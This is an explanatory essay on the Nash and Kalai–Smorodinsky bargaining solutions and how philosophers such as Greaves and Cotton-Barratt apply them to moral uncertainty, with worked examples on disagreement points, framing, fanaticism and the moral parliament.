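# Bargaining solutions for combining moral theories and stakeholders' preferences

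## How do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions pick an outcome?

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies parties who want different things but would all gain from an agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome in any such situation. The mathematician John Nash proposed the first in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), with cases in mind such as an employer facing a union or two states trading. Kalai and Smorodinsky laid the foundations for the best-known alternative in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Philosophers have since applied these rules to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and AI researchers have applied them to systems whose stakeholders disagree about what the system should do.

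Stakeholders, like moral theories, can rank the options differently when only one can be chosen, and there is no agreed scale for adding up what the options are worth. If Ana scores options out of 10 and Ben scores them out of 100, adding their scores mostly gives Ben what he wants. Rescaling helps only if someone knows how many of Ben's points should count as one of Ana's.

The problem is acute for moral theories. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the theory is true, and an option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a given theory. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the most popular proposal. MEC averages each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence, and selects the option with the highest average.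 This requires intertheoretic comparisons, which are comparisons between how much a difference matters on one theory and how much another difference matters on a second theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, someone can kill one person to save five, and she splits her credence between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. To apply MEC, she must know whether four extra deaths matter more according to utilitarianism than a killing matters according to the other theory. It's not clear what would make either answer true. Another rule, "My favourite theory", is to follow the theory with the highest credence. It needs no such comparison, but it would select an option that is slightly better on a theory with 51% credence even if that option is an atrocity on a theory with 49% credence. Bargaining solutions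 use information about how strongly each theory ranks its options without comparing anything across theories.

### The bargaining problem and the two formulas

A bargaining problem consists of the set of outcomes the parties could agree on and the disagreement point, which lists the utility each party receives if they reach no agreement. The utilities come from preferences over gambles. If Ben is indifferent between the cinema for certain and a coin toss between the beach and staying at home, his utility for the cinema is halfway between his utilities for the beach and home. His preferences fix only these relative positions, so the zero and unit of his scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

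The set of outcomes also includes gambles. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a couple who disagree about whether to go to the park or the cinema can agree to toss a coin. Any mixture of two available outcomes is therefore also available. This makes the set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

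Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the parties' utilities at an outcome, and d₁, d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below disagreement, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine household objects. In the best deal under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 rather than 17) but a smaller product (56). The product falls quickly as the gains become more unequal, and it is zero if anyone gains nothing.

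The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs one more quantity. Let b₁ be the most that party 1 could get at any outcome that leaves nobody below disagreement, and b₂ the same for party 2. The pair (b₁, b₂) is the ideal point, which is normally out of reach because the parties can't all have their favourite at once. The solution is the furthest available outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

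so that every party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. On a graph, draw a straight line from the disagreement point towards the ideal point and stop at the last available outcome. Howard Raiffa had proposed this rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute, according to Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*; Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms.

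Both rules depend heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing one unit of money, which each values in proportion to the amount. If both would have nothing without a deal, both rules give them half each. If Ana would have 0.4 and Ben nothing, both rules give her 0.7, her 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6. Neither formula specifies where the disagreement point comes from or whether a party may shift it by threats.

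There are two ways to read the formulas. Nash offered his as an account of what two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers should expect to get. Kıbrıs also describes a normative reading, in which a solution is a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so only the normative reading makes much sense for them.

### The axioms

Nash justified the product rule by listing four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showing that only this rule meets them all.

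Pareto efficiency requires that no available alternative be better for one party and worse for none. Symmetry requires that the parties receive the same utility if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. Scale independence requires the rule to select the same outcome when one party's utilities are restated in different units or from a different zero. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to select the same outcome when other outcomes become unavailable and the disagreement point stays fixed.

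The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) give a short proof. If we measure each party's gain in units of what the product rule would give it, the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have coordinates that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such an outcome would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The whole set of available outcomes therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto efficiency require the solution to pick (1, 1) from it. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice. Scale independence then lets us convert the result back to the original units.

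Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto efficiency, symmetry and scale independence, but replaced the condition about shrinking sets with a monotonicity axiom. It requires that if the set of outcomes expands while each party's best possible result stays the same, no party ends up with less. Their own version is somewhat stronger, but Roth points out that this one is enough. For two parties, the equal-fractions rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. The proof works in nearly the opposite direction to Nash's. It starts from a small symmetric set inside the real one, where symmetry and efficiency determine the outcome, and uses monotonicity to work outwards.

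### A worked example

Ana and Ben are dividing a cake. Ana's utility is her share, x. Ben's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x), so the first slices matter most to him and he dislikes gambling over how much he gets. If they can't agree, neither gets any cake, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so Ana gets two thirds of the cake. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their ideal utility. Either could have the whole cake, which is worth 1 to each, so the ideal point is (1, 1) and the solution satisfies x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. Maximising the sum of the two utilities gives x = 3/4.

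Now restate Ben's utilities in units half the size, so that all his numbers double. Nothing about Ben or the cake has changed.

| Rule | Ana's share | Ana's share after Ben's numbers double |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |

When Ben's numbers double, maximising the sum gives him the entire cake. The Nash product doubles at every outcome, so its maximum doesn't move. Ben's Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction doesn't change either, because its numerator and denominator both double. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same cake in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* but mistakenly lists Kalai–Smorodinsky as "not scale invariant" in a summary table. A rule that equalises raw gains instead of fractions is not scale invariant, since it also starts at 0.618 but moves to 0.828 when Ben's numbers double.

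For anyone who doubts that utilities are comparable between parties, the main attraction of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions is that both assume they aren't. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes them on this basis from the sum and equal-gains rules, which assume that utilities are comparable.

Although both rules are invariant to units, their outcomes still depend on the shape of a party's preferences. If Ben's utility were equal to his share, both rules would split the cake evenly. Because he is risk-averse, Ana gets more than half under both. Kıbrıs reports that, in two-party bargaining generally, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. It's far from obvious that an arbitrator should want this effect.

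The order of the three answers doesn't depend on the square root. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*, notes that with two parties the Nash outcome always lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and the outcome with the largest sum of normalised gains (gains as fractions of each party's best). Nash is therefore a compromise between equalising normalised gains and maximising their sum. In this example each party's best is 1, so that sum is just the plain sum.

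### Why the two solutions part

A set of outcomes with straight edges shows more clearly than the cake why the rules differ. In this example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the efficient outcomes lie on straight lines between the corners (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), with Ana's utility first. The problem is symmetric, so both rules choose (0.75, 0.75).

If we replace the middle corner with (1, 0.7), every earlier outcome remains available, and the most Ben can get at each level of utility above zero for Ana goes up. The ideal point is still (1, 1). Yet the Nash solution moves to the new corner, so Ben drops from 0.75 to 0.7 while Ana gets her maximum of 1. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives both of them about 0.77.

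It does seem odd that Ben should lose from an expansion that only improved his prospects, and the monotonicity axiom rules this out. But Nash's choice can be defended, because going from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) reduces Ben's gain by about 9% and raises Ana's by 30%. Under the product rule, a trade is an improvement whenever the proportional gain is large enough to make up for the proportional loss, whereas an equal-fractions rule excludes all such trades, even when the gain is large and the loss is small.

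Kalai–Smorodinsky has its own odd behaviour when outcomes are removed. Suppose we remove every outcome in the enlarged set that gives Ana more than 0.8. The rule had not selected any of these, and its old choice of about (0.77, 0.77) is still available. But Ana's best possible result has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so the line from the disagreement point tilts towards Ben, and the rule now selects roughly (0.65, 0.81). Ana loses about a sixth of her utility.

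In this case, Nash's defence of his axiom applies. He argued that if two people would agree that a bargain is fair, they should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others. That promise leaves them with a smaller problem that has the same fair bargain. Critics reply that the deleted options were relevant because they showed what each party could reasonably aspire to. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson on a contraction skewed against one party: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

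So the disagreement is about whether an unchosen option can give a party a claim. That is somewhat plausible psychologically for people negotiating over wages. It is harder to say for moral theories, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the point about aspirations has roughly as much merit there as it does among people.

### Three or more parties

Both lists of axioms include Pareto efficiency. The Nash solution is efficient with any number of parties. Every party's gain is positive at the Nash outcome, so an alternative that was better for one party and worse for none would have a larger product of gains, and the rule would have selected it instead.

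The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is efficient with two parties, but with three it can select an outcome that is worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal can choose between two plans or any lottery over them, including lotteries with some chance of disagreement, which is worth 0 to everyone. The first plan is worth (1, 0, 1) to Ana, Ben and Cal, and the second is worth (0, 1, 1). Each could get at most 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1), and the rule requires an outcome at which all three get the same. But Cal always gets as much as Ana and Ben combined, so the three can be equal only if they all get zero. The rule therefore selects (0, 0, 0), which is no better than disagreement. The Nash solution selects a coin toss between the plans, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) and is better for everyone.

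This example, which is Roth's, doesn't allow Cal to throw utility away. If it did, the rule would pick a better outcome, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but would still discard half of Cal's utility without benefiting anyone.

Roth proved that no rule for three or more parties can satisfy Pareto efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together. In the example, every efficient outcome is a lottery between the two plans and gives Cal 1. If the set is enlarged to include every outcome in which nobody gets more than 1 and the three utilities total at most 2, the problem becomes symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each party 2/3. Cal's utility then falls from 1 to 2/3 even though the set has grown and the ideal point hasn't moved, which violates monotonicity.

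The usual repair keeps efficiency and gives up some monotonicity. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, characterised a rule that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Driesen (2016) describes the same procedure. In Roth's example, the rule raises Ana and Ben to 0.5, where neither can rise further without lowering the other, and then raises Cal to 1. In the enlarged problem it gives everyone 2/3, so Cal still loses from the expansion. Imai's monotonicity condition applies only between what he calls comparable domains. Using Kalai–Smorodinsky for a committee of moral theories or a population of stakeholders requires this version or something like it.

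### The weights behind the Nash solution

The Nash solution avoids comparing utilities, but its outcome is also one that a weighted sum would select. This is the result that falls out of Nash's proof. After the rescaling, no available outcome had coordinates summing to more than 2, and the Nash outcome reached exactly 2. In the original units, that means the Nash outcome maximises

w₁(u₁ − d₁) + w₂(u₂ − d₂)

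where each weight is one divided by that party's gain at the Nash outcome. The same holds for more parties. In the cake example the gains are 0.667 and 0.577, so the weights are 1.5 for Ana and about 1.73 for Ben, and maximising 1.5x + 1.73√(1 − x) does give x = 2/3. If Ben's numbers double, his gain doubles and his weight halves, which is another way to see why the units drop out.

When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash solution to moral theories, they raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence, and the weights become credence divided by gain. This resembles MEC with the exchange rates between theories filled in, except that the rates change with the set of available outcomes. In the problem with corners at (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), Ana and Ben have equal weights. If the middle corner moves to (1, 0.7), a unit of Ben's utility counts 1.43 times as much as a unit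 of Ana's, even though their preferences haven't changed. The weights can't be fixed in advance because they depend on the gains at the Nash outcome itself.

The equivalence also depends on allowing lotteries. Suppose the only outcomes are (1, 1) and (4, 0.2), with disagreement at (0, 0) and no lotteries. The outcome (1, 1) has the larger product, 1 against 0.8. Its corresponding weights are 1 and 1, but with those weights (4, 0.2) has the larger sum, 4.2 against 2. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash outcome is a lottery with about a 46% chance of (4, 0.2), which maximises both the product and the sum under its own corresponding weights.

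## What does Nash bargaining between moral theories recommend?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat each moral theory in which a person has some credence as a party to a bargain. Because people rarely have equal credence in every theory, they use the asymmetric Nash solution, which selects the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Here each u and d is a choiceworthiness according to one theory, and each p is the person's credence in that theory. As with the plain Nash product, a theory's units don't affect the choice, so the model needs no intertheoretic comparisons. Like MEC, however, it needs each theory to rank gambles as expected utility theory requires, because the choiceworthiness numbers come from those rankings. This excludes a theory that judges every gamble by its worst possible result.

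Using credences as exponents also means that it doesn't matter how finely a person divides her theories. Suppose she has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a Kantian theory, and then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two versions, each with 30% credence, that evaluate all her options identically. "My favourite theory" now recommends following the Kantian theory, though nothing of substance has changed. In the Nash product, the two versions have the same gain x, and x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, so the product is unchanged.

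### Where would the theories be without a deal?

When a union and an employer fail to agree, the result may be a strike, but nothing comparable happens when two moral theories that one person is weighing fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and look for a choice that makes the model's verdicts sensible. They list several candidates but don't settle on one.

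One candidate gives each theory the value of its worst available outcome. But a hopeless option can then affect the choice between the others. In one of their examples, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans. The last of his four applications proposes to inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals in the hope of learning something about migraine.

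| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 for the all-animals theory and 0 for the other theory. Disease eradication wins because it brings gains of 5 and 9, while each of the other two applications leaves one theory with no gain. Adding the rat experiments lowers the all-animals theory's worst outcome to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 for cash transfers and 65 and 9 for disease eradication, so cash transfers win with the larger product (600 against 585). Including the rat experiments therefore changes which application gets the money, even though nobody would fund the experiments themselves.

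Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only the Pareto efficient options when looking for each theory's worst outcome. That removes the problem here, but it would return if the experiments had a small benefit that raised their value on the humans-only theory from 0 to 10.1. They would then be Pareto efficient, and the money would move to cash transfers again.

Another candidate for the disagreement point is the random dictator point, the expected result of a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to its credence. This guarantees every theory a minimum in line with its credence, which seems fair, but credence then counts twice, once in the disagreement point and once in the exponents. The random dictator point is also undefined when a theory has several tied favourites that another theory ranks differently.

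The remaining candidates come from outside the theories, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Doing nothing is often not neutral between the theories. If the choice is whether to kill one person to save five, a theory that forbids killing recommends doing nothing. Every alternative is worse according to that theory, so the model recommends doing nothing even if the decision-maker's credence in the theory is 1%.

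### Two options, then three

Most of the model's clearest results use each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point. Suppose there are two options, T₁ ranks one higher and T₂ ranks the other higher, and the person may choose any lottery over them. Let p be the credence in T₁ and q the probability of the option T₁ ranks higher. T₁'s gain is q times the difference in value between the options according to T₁, and T₂'s gain is (1 − q) times the difference according to T₂. These differences only multiply the Nash product by a constant, so the solution maximises q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p). The maximum is at q = p, which is the random dictator point.

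This result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the stakes should matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food, and who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. Abstaining seems appropriate, but the model recommends that she eat meat with probability 60%. The recommendation would be the same if eating meat were only a trivial fault on the second theory.

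Adding a third option can change the recommendation. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with T₁'s value first, and let p be the credence in T₁. The model recommends the middle option without a lottery for any p between 0.3 and 0.7. Each percentage point of probability moved from the middle option to T₁'s favourite initially lowers T₂'s gain by 1% and raises T₁'s by 0.3/0.7 of 1%, or about 0.43%. The exponents weight these proportional changes by credence, so the move helps only if 0.43p is greater than 1 − p, which requires p above 0.7. The lower limit follows by symmetry. At a credence of 0.8, the model recommends a lottery with a one-third chance of T₁'s favourite and a two-thirds chance of the middle option.

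So the model can respond to stakes after all, but only within each theory. It can take into account that the difference between two options is small according to T₂, compared with the differences between other options on the menu. It can't compare how much a choice matters according to T₁ with how much it matters according to T₂.

### One bargain or two

The choice of menu therefore matters a great deal. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory that slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction. Her other 50% is in a common-sense theory that slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. In each pair of values, the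 utilitarian theory's value comes first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If she treats these as two separate problems, each has two options over which the theories disagree, so she should flip a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is (0, 0). A quarter of the time she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which is close to the worst result on both theories. If she treats the choices as one problem with four options, then under the model she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction. That is worth (9, 9), and it is the solution for any credence in the utilitarian theory between 5% and 95%.

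Using the larger problem wouldn't resolve this, because it also leaves out choices Jenny will face next week. The only model that leaves nothing out covers every decision she will ever make, and nobody can work with such a model. A usable theory has to give roughly the right answer when applied to a manageable part of a life, and since a life can be divided in many ways, it should give roughly the same answer for most of them. Nash bargaining doesn't, and the difference between (0, 0) and (9, 9) matters according to both theories.

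The trouble comes from the weights that the Nash solution implies, which are each theory's credence divided by its gain. When Jenny considers the killing alone, the options differ by 1 unit of value on the utilitarian theory and by 19 on the common-sense theory, and the coin flip is optimal only if a unit of utilitarian value counts 19 times as much as a unit of common-sense value. When she considers the donation alone, the ratio is reversed, so she gives each theory more weight per unit on the issue where it has less at stake.

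Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, generalise this point using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and she never goes against a preference that all her theories share, then all her choices maximise the same weighted sum of the theories' values. Any one Nash choice maximises some weighted sum, but generally no single set of weights fits a series of Nash choices, so Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash solution is not a rational way to handle more than one decision.

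It breaks the independence axiom. Someone with equal credence in two theories may be indifferent between the theories' favourite options and still strictly prefer a coin toss between them, which no one maximising expected value could do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't regard this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC has to break one of the axioms. That seems right, but Jenny's case is harder to dismiss, because the inconsistency makes her worse off according to both theories.

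*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025), which defends a different bargaining theory, argues that there is a principled way to choose the menu. A theory of what to do under uncertainty is meant to guide people making a decision, so the options should be the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide now on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over all four, which gives (9, 9). Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the unmanageable model never comes up.

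This picks out a menu, and in Jenny's case a sensible one, but the choice of menu still matters just as much. If Jenny learns about the donation only after she has dealt with the first problem, she is back to two coin flips. Two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead of them could also get different advice because one is better at planning.

### The price of compromise

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product doesn't change which outcome is best, and it turns the product into a sum:

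p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + …

This looks like MEC, except that it averages the logarithm of each theory's gain. A logarithm rises quickly at first and then flattens, so raising a small gain matters more than raising a large one by the same amount. Maximizing this average is in effect the same as being risk-averse about which theory is true.

Here is a small case where this matters. A coin will land heads or tails, and a person has equal credence in two theories. Act A is worth 2 on T₁ and 1 on T₂ if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act B is worth 2 on T₁ and 1 on T₂ either way. If the two scales are comparable, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5 and MEC is indifferent. But A is worth 1.5 in expectation on each theory, whereas B is worth 2 on one and 1 on the other. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the Nash products are 1.5 for A and about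 1.41 for B, so the model prefers A. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft gives 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

The Nash solution looks attractive when applied to charity. James has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether reducing poverty or improving animal welfare does more good per dollar. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. If each dollar to a cause does as much good as the last, MEC can't explain that inclination, since it recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. With each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution recommends splitting the money in proportion to his credences.

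However, the logarithm applies to each theory's *expected* gain. If James has 70% credence in the theory that favours poverty, a 70–30 split gives the two theories 70% and 30% of their greatest possible gains. A weighted coin that sends all the money to poverty with probability 70%, and otherwise all of it to animals, gives them the same expected gains, so the model ranks the two options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to let a coin decide, and it's hard to disagree. People seem to want to split because they want to be sure of doing some good whichever theory is true, and the coin doesn't provide that.

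One defence of the coin they consider is that if a great many donors flipped weighted coins, the total would be split in roughly the right proportions anyway. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, and that one should first work out what a single donor ought to do. If each extra dollar to a cause does less good than the last, the model does rank the split above the coin, but then MEC may recommend a split too.

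### When a theory with 1% credence gets its way

A standard complaint against MEC is fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dictates a choice because the stakes are enormous under that theory. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so under MEC even a very small credence in their sentience could lead her to devote her life to them.

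Under Nash bargaining, a theory can't gain influence just by assigning larger numbers to outcomes, because the result doesn't depend on the units each theory uses. If there are two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, a theory with 1% credence gets a 1% chance of its favourite option.

Other disagreement points can let fanaticism back in. Suppose the options are a₁, which T₁ prefers, and a₂, which T₂ prefers, and both theories rate both options above the disagreement point d. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the solution is a₂ outright, with no lottery, when

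p₂ / p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

Suppose we have 1% credence in T₂ and 99% in T₁. T₁ rates a₁ at 201 above the disagreement point and a₂ at 200, while T₂ rates them at 0.5 and 1.5. The first bracket is 1/200 and the second is 1.5/1, so the right-hand side is 0.0075. The left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so the condition holds. Nash bargaining therefore recommends a₂, even though we have 99% credence in T₁, which prefers a₁.

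Starting from a₂, a full switch to a₁ would raise T₁'s gain of 200 by 1, or 0.5%, and lower T₂'s gain of 1.5 by 1, or about 67%. Weighted by credence, the increase is roughly 0.50% and the decrease 0.67%, so even a small step towards a₁ lowers the product.

Whether this is objectionable depends on what the numbers represent. If a₁ and a₂ are nearly equally good according to T₁, it seems sensible to choose the one T₂ ranks higher. But a difference of 1 on T₁'s scale could represent a hundred lives, and the disagreement point could be 20,000 lives worse than a₂. The hundred lives then look small only in comparison with an outcome that nobody proposes to bring about. A disagreement point that is terrible according to a theory weakens that theory's bargaining position, however high its credence. Without a good reason for choosing that point, it's hard to see why the theory should lose influence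 because of it.

Fanaticism also may not be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids it must be timid, meaning that it sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize that comes with an arbitrarily small drop in the probability of success.

### Is normalised MEC any better?

The natural alternative to the Nash solution is a version of MEC that also needs no prior comparisons between theories. It rescales each theory's values to have the same spread across the options, measured by the range or the standard deviation, and then maximises their credence-weighted average. When the spread is measured by the range and the Nash solution's disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the two rules compare as follows.

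| Case | Nash | Range-normalised MEC |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, 60% credence in T₁ | 60–40 lottery | T₁'s favourite |
| (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1), equal credences | Compromise | Compromise |
| The same options, 80% credence in T₁ | Lottery: 1/3 T₁'s favourite, 2/3 compromise | T₁'s favourite |
| Abdullah's grants, without the rat experiments | Disease eradication | Disease eradication |
| Abdullah's grants, with the rat experiments | Cash transfers | Cash transfers |
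| Jenny's choices, taken separately | Two coin flips | Tie in each choice |
| Jenny's choices, taken together | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |

Nash and MEC both choose the compromise at credences from 0.3 to 0.7. At other credences, Nash hedges with a lottery, while MEC chooses the favourite of the theory with higher credence. Abdullah's useless application distorts both rules' recommendations in the same way, and using the standard deviation instead of the range doesn't change this. Restricting the calculation to Pareto efficient options helps both rules equally.

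The rows for Jenny matter most for the comparison because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in their draft, count the framing problem as a point in favour of MEC. They argue that MEC gives the same verdict on separate and combined choices as long as the theories agree that the issues are independent. That is true if the exchange rate between theories stays fixed. But if Jenny normalises afresh within each choice, both theories' differences become equal in size, so each choice is a tie, and killing one person while funding the homeless is as permissible as any other option. The framing argument therefore favours only versions of MEC that normalise once, over a much larger set of possible options that someone has to specify, and then keep the resulting exchange rate. A defender of Nash could similarly bargain once over a very large problem and use the implied weights for every later choice, but from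 then on she would be maximising a weighted sum.

Two recent economics papers add to the case against Nash bargaining. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) combines some of the standard bargaining axioms with axioms about rational attitudes to risk, and derives the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the parties' normalised gains. This solution is the same as range-normalised MEC when credences are equal and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst outcome. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is consistent with the paper's rationality condition for combining preferences. Someone who rejects expected utility reasoning about moral uncertainty will give these results little weight.

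Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have moved towards bargaining. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that it was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and thought that the best case for resisting this conclusion rested on fanaticism. In the abstract of a 2023 working paper, they still judged MEC superior, but in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better. They also now present the bargaining model as a way to make precise a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that moral theories be treated like delegates to a parliament. They find that the model does much of what supporters of that idea hoped for, and that normalised MEC does too.

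The main objections remain in the published version. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote its conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior", and they respond to its objections about randomising and the arbitrary choice between small and large problems. This more even verdict seems better, at least when bargaining is compared with a version of MEC that normalises within each choice, since that version also has the framing problem.

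## What changes if moral theories hold votes or shares of a budget?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt start from Nash's formula and look for a disagreement point that gives sensible verdicts. Other philosophers start from a parliament or a market, a familiar setting that already suggests what happens if nobody makes a deal.

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post based on work with the philosopher Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) proposed the moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which moral theories hold seats in proportion to a person's credence in them. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In his example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which says to maximise the total amount of happiness. The utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on most issues in return for concessions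 on the few they care about most. The person might then give part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

Bostrom called the parliament a kind of metaphor and said it was under-determined. He wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had no full account of how to do it, and no rule for setting the agenda. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) fills some of these gaps.

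### How the voting works

Suppose the parliament has 100 seats, one for each percentage point of credence. Before each decision, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30% chance.

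Under ordinary plurality voting, a bloc of 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. Proportional chances voting gives the bloc a reason to bargain even with small groups, because every vote against it lowers its chance of getting what it wants.

The drawback is that the lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposed. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a stipulation from Bostrom's sketch. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

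Newberry and Ord say this still protects minorities, but it does so only if the bargaining produces a compromise that gets the most votes. If there are two options and no deal to make, the option preferred by a theory with 60% credence wins.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare, then the clams, then the lentils. She has some credence in each of four moral theories.

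| Theory | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count, but clams' welfare is negligible | 30% | Clams |
| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both count | 10% | Lentils |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Clams or lentils |

"My favourite theory" recommends the pork. "My favourite option" recommends the clams, because they are the dinner most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose the lentils, because everyone outside Human Welfare has a reason to bargain against pork, the Animal Welfare delegates have a reason to bargain against clams, and nobody strongly objects to lentils. They call this "a reasonable assessment" rather than deriving it, since the example doesn't specify precisely how strongly each theory ranks the dinners.

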